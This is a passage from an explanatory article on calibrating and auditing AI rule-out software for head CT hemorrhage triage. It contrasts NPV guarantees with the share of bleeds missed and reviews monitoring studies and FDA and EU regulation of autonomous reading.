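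Li and colleagues tested a related method in a lung cancer study. Adjusting one model's scores for the lower prevalence in the new patients cut the share needing human review from 100% to 42.5%, but on average the adjusted rule cleared 39% of the patients who died within two years. The overall coverage of the prediction sets barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. The same adjustment made almost no difference with their second model. The cohort was small and the results varied widely between random splits, so the 39% is a rough estimate.

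The closest work on head CT also used prediction sets. Gamble, Faghani and Erickson (2024), in *Applying Conformal Prediction to a Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, studied 491 scans from CQ500, a public collection from New Delhi that three senior radiologists had labelled. They set aside the scans that all three considered free of hemorrhage and divided the rest into "definite" images, on which the radiologists agreed, and "challenging" ones, on which the radiologists disagreed about at least one type of bleed.

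The model checked single slices for five types of hemorrhage. Gamble and colleagues trained it on 10,815 definite slices and used another 1,546 for calibration. For each type, they ranked the model's confidence scores on the calibration slices separately for the presence and the absence of a bleed. A new slice's position in these rankings determined which labels went into its prediction set. They treated a slice as challenging if the set contained both the presence and absence of one type, or more than one type of bleed.

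This rule flagged 6,837 of the 6,856 challenging slices, or 99.7%, and none of the 1,545 definite test slices. On the definite test slices, the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 0.920. Its sensitivity on the challenging slices was only 14.5%, so sending them to a radiologist would be valuable.

The preprint version, *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning*, gives reasons to be cautious about those numbers. Gamble and colleagues chose two of the method's settings, including the threshold for entering a prediction set, by trying 441 combinations on the test slices and keeping the best, so the F1 score and the perfect result on definite slices are probably too favorable. With the same settings, the model raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the slices from hemorrhage-free CQ500 scans. On a large outside collection from the Radiological Society of North America,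 its sensitivity was 70.3% and its specificity was 68.0%. All the challenging slices came from CQ500, so the study doesn't show whether the 99.7% would hold at another hospital.

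## Checking whether the low-risk group is safe

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that patients with low-risk scans "can be prepared for discharge". Whether that is safe depends on which error the low-risk limit controls, and the preprint's formal goal and its algorithm use the same α for two different rates:

- Goal: P(low-risk | abnormal and decided) ≤ α
- Algorithm: P(abnormal | low-risk) ≤ α

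The share of low-risk scans that are abnormal is 1 − NPV, and it can be small even when a large share of the abnormal scans are labeled low-risk. With both targets at 95%, only 5.8% of the routine scans that the isotonic version labeled low-risk were abnormal, but it gave that label to about 65% of the abnormal scans on which it made a decision (roughly 330 of 507).

### From NPV to the missed share

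Abnormal scans in the low-risk group make up (1 − NPV) × (low-risk share) of all scans, where the low-risk share is the fraction of scans ruled out. Dividing by the prevalence gives

missed share = (1 − NPV) × low-risk share ÷ prevalence

Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans are abnormal, and the method rules out 900 scans with an NPV of 95%. The low-risk group then contains 45 abnormal scans. That is 5% of the group, which meets the hospital's limit exactly, but it is 45% of all the abnormal scans.

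The preprint's results on the routine series are similar to this example. Both targets were again 95%, and the missed shares below assume that 10% of those scans were abnormal.

| Version | Scans ruled out | Abnormal among them | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic | 93% | 5.8% | about 54% |
| Logistic | 92% | 5.3% | about 49% |
| Threshold | 77% | 3.7% | about 29% |

The threshold version met its NPV target but still put more than a quarter of the abnormal scans in the low-risk group. On the curated series, where the NPV guarantee failed, the shares of abnormal scans missed were 55%, 44% and 20%.

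A hospital could try to fix this by raising the minimum NPV. To keep the missed share at 5% while ruling out 90% of scans at 10% prevalence, it would need an NPV of about 99.4%. Certifying that NPV takes at least 414 low-risk calibration scans if none are abnormal, and many more if any are.

When the prevalence is below the error limit, the NPV guarantee gives no protection. In the Stockholm hospital studied by Järlevi and colleagues, 4.5% of 3,902 head CTs showed a bleed. If a hospital calibrated on those scans with a 5% limit and δ at 0.1, the upper bound on the bleed rate for the whole set would be just under 5%. The search could then accept a threshold that rules out every scan and misses every bleed.

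### When NPV is the right target

Angelopoulos and colleagues could reply that the main use of their method is to order the radiologists' reading list. Radiologists still read every scan, so the hospital mostly needs to know how much urgent work is left at the bottom of the list, and NPV describes that well.

There is some evidence that reordering helps. Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, simulated a queue of head CTs sorted by estimated probability of hemorrhage. The median wait for scans with a bleed fell substantially, and other scans waited only slightly longer. But the median can fall even if patients whose bleeds get the lowest scores wait longer than before. This sorting uses only the score, so a hospital that only wants a better queue may not need a low-risk group.

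NPV matters for discharge too. If it were 99.99%, few people would object to a high missed share. At 95%, the software in the example above would send home 45 patients with abnormal scans per 1,000 scanned, and a radiologist would have caught many of them. A hospital that plans to stop reading low-risk scans should therefore set limits on both NPV and the missed share.

### Limiting the missed share directly

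A different calculation controls the missed share, using only the abnormal scans in the calibration set:

1. Sort the scores of the n abnormal calibration scans from lowest to highest.
2. Let k be the whole part of α × (n + 1).
3. Rule out only scans that score below the k-th smallest of those scores. If k is zero, rule out nothing.

With 300 abnormal scans and a 5% limit, α × (n + 1) is 15.05, so k is 15 and the threshold is the fifteenth-lowest score. A new abnormal scan from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 301 positions in the ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest 15 positions, so the probability is 15/301, or just under 5%.

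The calculation needs at least 19 abnormal scans for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. If 10% of scans are abnormal, a hospital would have to label about 190 scans to find 19 abnormal ones, 990 to find 99, and 3,000 to find 300.

This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so it is weaker than the one in the preprint. With 300 abnormal scans, the true missed share would usually be between 3% and 7%, and it would exceed 5% for about 46% of calibration sets. A hospital that wants the limit to hold for at least 90% of calibration sets can apply the binomial bound to the abnormal scans, which means using the tenth-lowest score instead of the fifteenth. The minimum number of abnormal scans then rises to 45 for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit.

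The main drawback is a larger undecided group. In the test of Yoon and colleagues' hand-set rule, 43 of 191 abnormal scans were labeled low-risk, and a 5% limit would have allowed only nine. The other 34 had at most one suspicious slice, like most normal scans, so moving them out of the low-risk group would probably move many normal scans out too. How many depends on how well the model separates normal scans from abnormal ones.

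The limit on the missed share still holds if a hospital starts seeing more bleeds of the same kinds, because prevalence alone doesn't change that share. But a low missed share doesn't guarantee a high NPV. At the referral center with 62.7% prevalence, if a rule cleared 5% of abnormal scans and half of normal ones, 14% of the scans in its low-risk group would be abnormal. To meet both limits, the hospital can calculate both thresholds and use the lower one, provided the NPV search tested it.

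### An audit on lung cancer patients

Li and colleagues tested this kind of rule in their audit of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom had died within two years. If a patient was predicted to survive, the rules could "release" them without human review. The audit was retrospective, so nobody acted on the predictions.

They compared a pooled rule, which sets one cut-off using all the calibration patients, with a classwise rule, which sets a separate cut-off for each outcome. The classwise cut-off for deaths is equivalent to the k-th-smallest rule above. The allowed error rate was 10%. The results are averages over 200 random splits for the model that used clinical data.

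| Rule | Sent to human review | Share of deaths released |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, original scores | 100% | 0% |
| Pooled, scores adjusted for prevalence | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Classwise | 95.6% | 1.7% |

Under the adjusted pooled rule, 14.8% of the released patients died, compared with 22.8% of the whole cohort. The rule therefore selected healthier patients, but it released so many people that they still included many of those who died. In the worst 5% of splits, it released at least 77% of the patients who died.

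The pooled rule's guarantee permits this. It allows errors for 10% of all patients, and all of those errors could be among the patients who died. Since only 22.8% of the cohort died, the prediction sets could leave out the correct outcome for up to 44% of those patients. Survivors also make up most of the calibration set, so their scores largely determine the cut-off.

The classwise rule avoided most of these releases by sending nearly everyone to review. Li and colleagues attribute this to having too few deaths to calibrate on, which is certainly part of the problem. But the model probably also didn't separate the two outcomes well enough for a safe rule to release many people. When the researchers increased the calibration group from 31 to 61 patients, the chance of having too few deaths fell from 77% to 1%, yet the rule still sent 85% of patients to review.

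Li and colleagues tested rules built on prediction sets, so their results don't show that the preprint's algorithm would have failed in the same way. With a 10% limit and δ at 0.1, that algorithm would have needed at least 22 low-risk calibration patients with no deaths among them. Only 31 calibration patients were available, so it would probably have released nobody. The audit still shows why a hospital should measure the missed share directly instead of inferring it from another guarantee.

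### What to check before launch

The labels should be checked first because both kinds of limit depend on them. Bleeds that the original radiologist overlooked make the NPV look better than it is. The missed-share calculation leaves those scans out, so it is calibrated on bleeds that are easier to see. A second radiologist should reread a random sample of the low-risk scans labelled normal, without seeing the first report. Even if 300 rereadings found nothing, up to about 0.8% of such scans could still be abnormal, at 90% confidence. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a 5% limit, but it is far too large for a 0.1% limit.

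The hospital can then simulate the new workflow on old scans. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices (2023)* describes the usual approach for mammograms, which combines the software's decisions with radiologists' existing readings. For head CT, the important count is how many abnormal scans radiologists caught that the software would have removed from the queue. The hospital should report it with the prevalence and the low-risk share, so that others can see how much of the NPV is due to the mix of patients rather than the software.

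Counting each patient once, at the first scan of a visit, gives a better idea of how many new bleeds the software would miss. Follow-up scans should be counted separately.

An acceptable average can also hide a bad result for one group of patients. Suppose a tenth of low-risk scans come from people with earlier brain surgery, and 20% of these patients' low-risk scans are abnormal. If the rate among the other low-risk scans is 3.3%, the low-risk group still meets a 5% limit. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each important group of patients, but it would need a supply of abnormal scans from each one.

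Neither limit reflects how serious a missed bleed is. A trace of blood that needs no treatment counts the same as a hematoma that needs surgery. The hospital should list the missed bleeds by size and by what happened to the patient. It could also apply the missed-share calculation to dangerous bleeds alone, with a stricter limit. A 1% limit would require 99 scans with dangerous bleeds, which might take a small hospital years to collect.

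### Monitoring and recalibration

Once a hospital stops reading low-risk scans, it stops getting labels for them. It would learn of a missed bleed only if the patient came back, and the patient might go to another hospital. Radiologists therefore need to keep reading a random sample of low-risk scans.

A small sample is a fairly unreliable way to detect a rise in the share of low-risk scans that are abnormal. If the share is 5%, a sample of 100 has about a 3% chance of containing ten or more abnormal scans. If it doubles to 10%, that chance is still only about 55%. A hospital that reads 100 low-risk scans a week would probably notice the change within a few weeks, but by then it might have sent many patients home.

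A hospital can detect some warning signs without labels, such as a shift in the scores or a sudden change in the share of scans classified as low-risk. It should recalibrate after a software update, a change of equipment, or the addition of a new source of patients. Radiologists should go back to reading every scan until recalibration is finished.

Recalibrating often has its own risk, because each new calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. With δ at 0.1 and a fresh set every month, the chance of at least one bad threshold in a year could be as high as 72%. A hospital that recalibrates often should choose a smaller δ, which requires more scans.

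In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford (2025) describe a way to monitor individual predictions without labels. They trained five hemorrhage detectors on 18,370 scans and compared the detectors' answers with those of an FDA-cleared product. The more of the five that agree with the product, the more confidence the radiologist should have in its answer. The monitor needs only the product's output, so it works with commercial software whose internals are secret.

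They tested it on 2,919 scans.

| Product's answer | All five detectors agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,479 | 848 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 |

The counts imply that the product, which is already cleared for sale, missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds, or 40%. Yet at a prevalence of 5%, Fang and colleagues put its NPV, the share of its negative answers that are correct, at 98%. This is the same gap between NPV and the share of bleeds missed.

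All five detectors also missed 117 of those 532 bleeds, so in those cases the monitor would have raised the radiologist's confidence in a wrong answer. The scans that all six models got wrong mostly had extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. Adding more models helps less when they all tend to get the same scans wrong.

The monitor was much more useful for positive answers than for negative ones. At 5% prevalence, flagging doubtful positive answers could improve accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on 0.14% of cases. For negative answers, the possible gain was 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4%. The gain for negative answers roughly matched the false alarms at 15% prevalence and outweighed them at 30%. These gains assume that radiologists correct the errors the monitor flags. The monitor would therefore be least helpful for checking the low-risk group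 at hospitals where bleeds are rare.

In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that the monitor's performance also varied by gender, age and race. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to support monitoring as a condition of deployment, because many hospitals lack the means to do it alone.

### Whether software may clear scans without a reader

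US rules for radiology triage software don't allow the discharge use if it leaves scans unread. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and according to the Federal Register (2020), the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". Software that moves high-risk head CTs to the front of the list fits this category, and the FDA cleared a hemorrhage detector, CuraRad-ICH, under it in an April 2020 letter. A product that signed off scans by itself would need a different regulatory route to market.

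On April 1, 2026, the FDA rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software, including triage tools, from premarket review. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the petition argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a product less safe. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition may not be known until after a misdiagnosis. This concern is even greater when no radiologist looks at the scan.

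The FDA pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future changes to its product and the agency reviews them in advance. Such a plan might suit a product whose thresholds vary by hospital. New US clearances still cover assistance with triage. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports one from November 2026 for "adjunctive" use.

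The European Union has gone further. In 2022, Oxipit obtained clearance there for ChestLink, which reads some chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a similar certification for mammograms. Its software reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers organized screening programs and excludes patients with symptoms, according to Constantin (2026) in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*.

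Vara credits the approval to its monitoring system, which tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything. The company says this provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Vara doesn't expect screening programs to adopt the unread mode immediately.

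The evidence for that mode is weaker than the size of Vara's main study suggests. Among more than 460,000 women, radiologists found more cancers with AI support, but the study compared two forms of double reading, as MedTech Dive reports. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so NPV could be high even if the software cleared many of the cancers. Vara's certificate doesn't cover emergency head CTs, and a product that cleared them without a radiologist's reading would need its own approval and evidence on missed bleeds.
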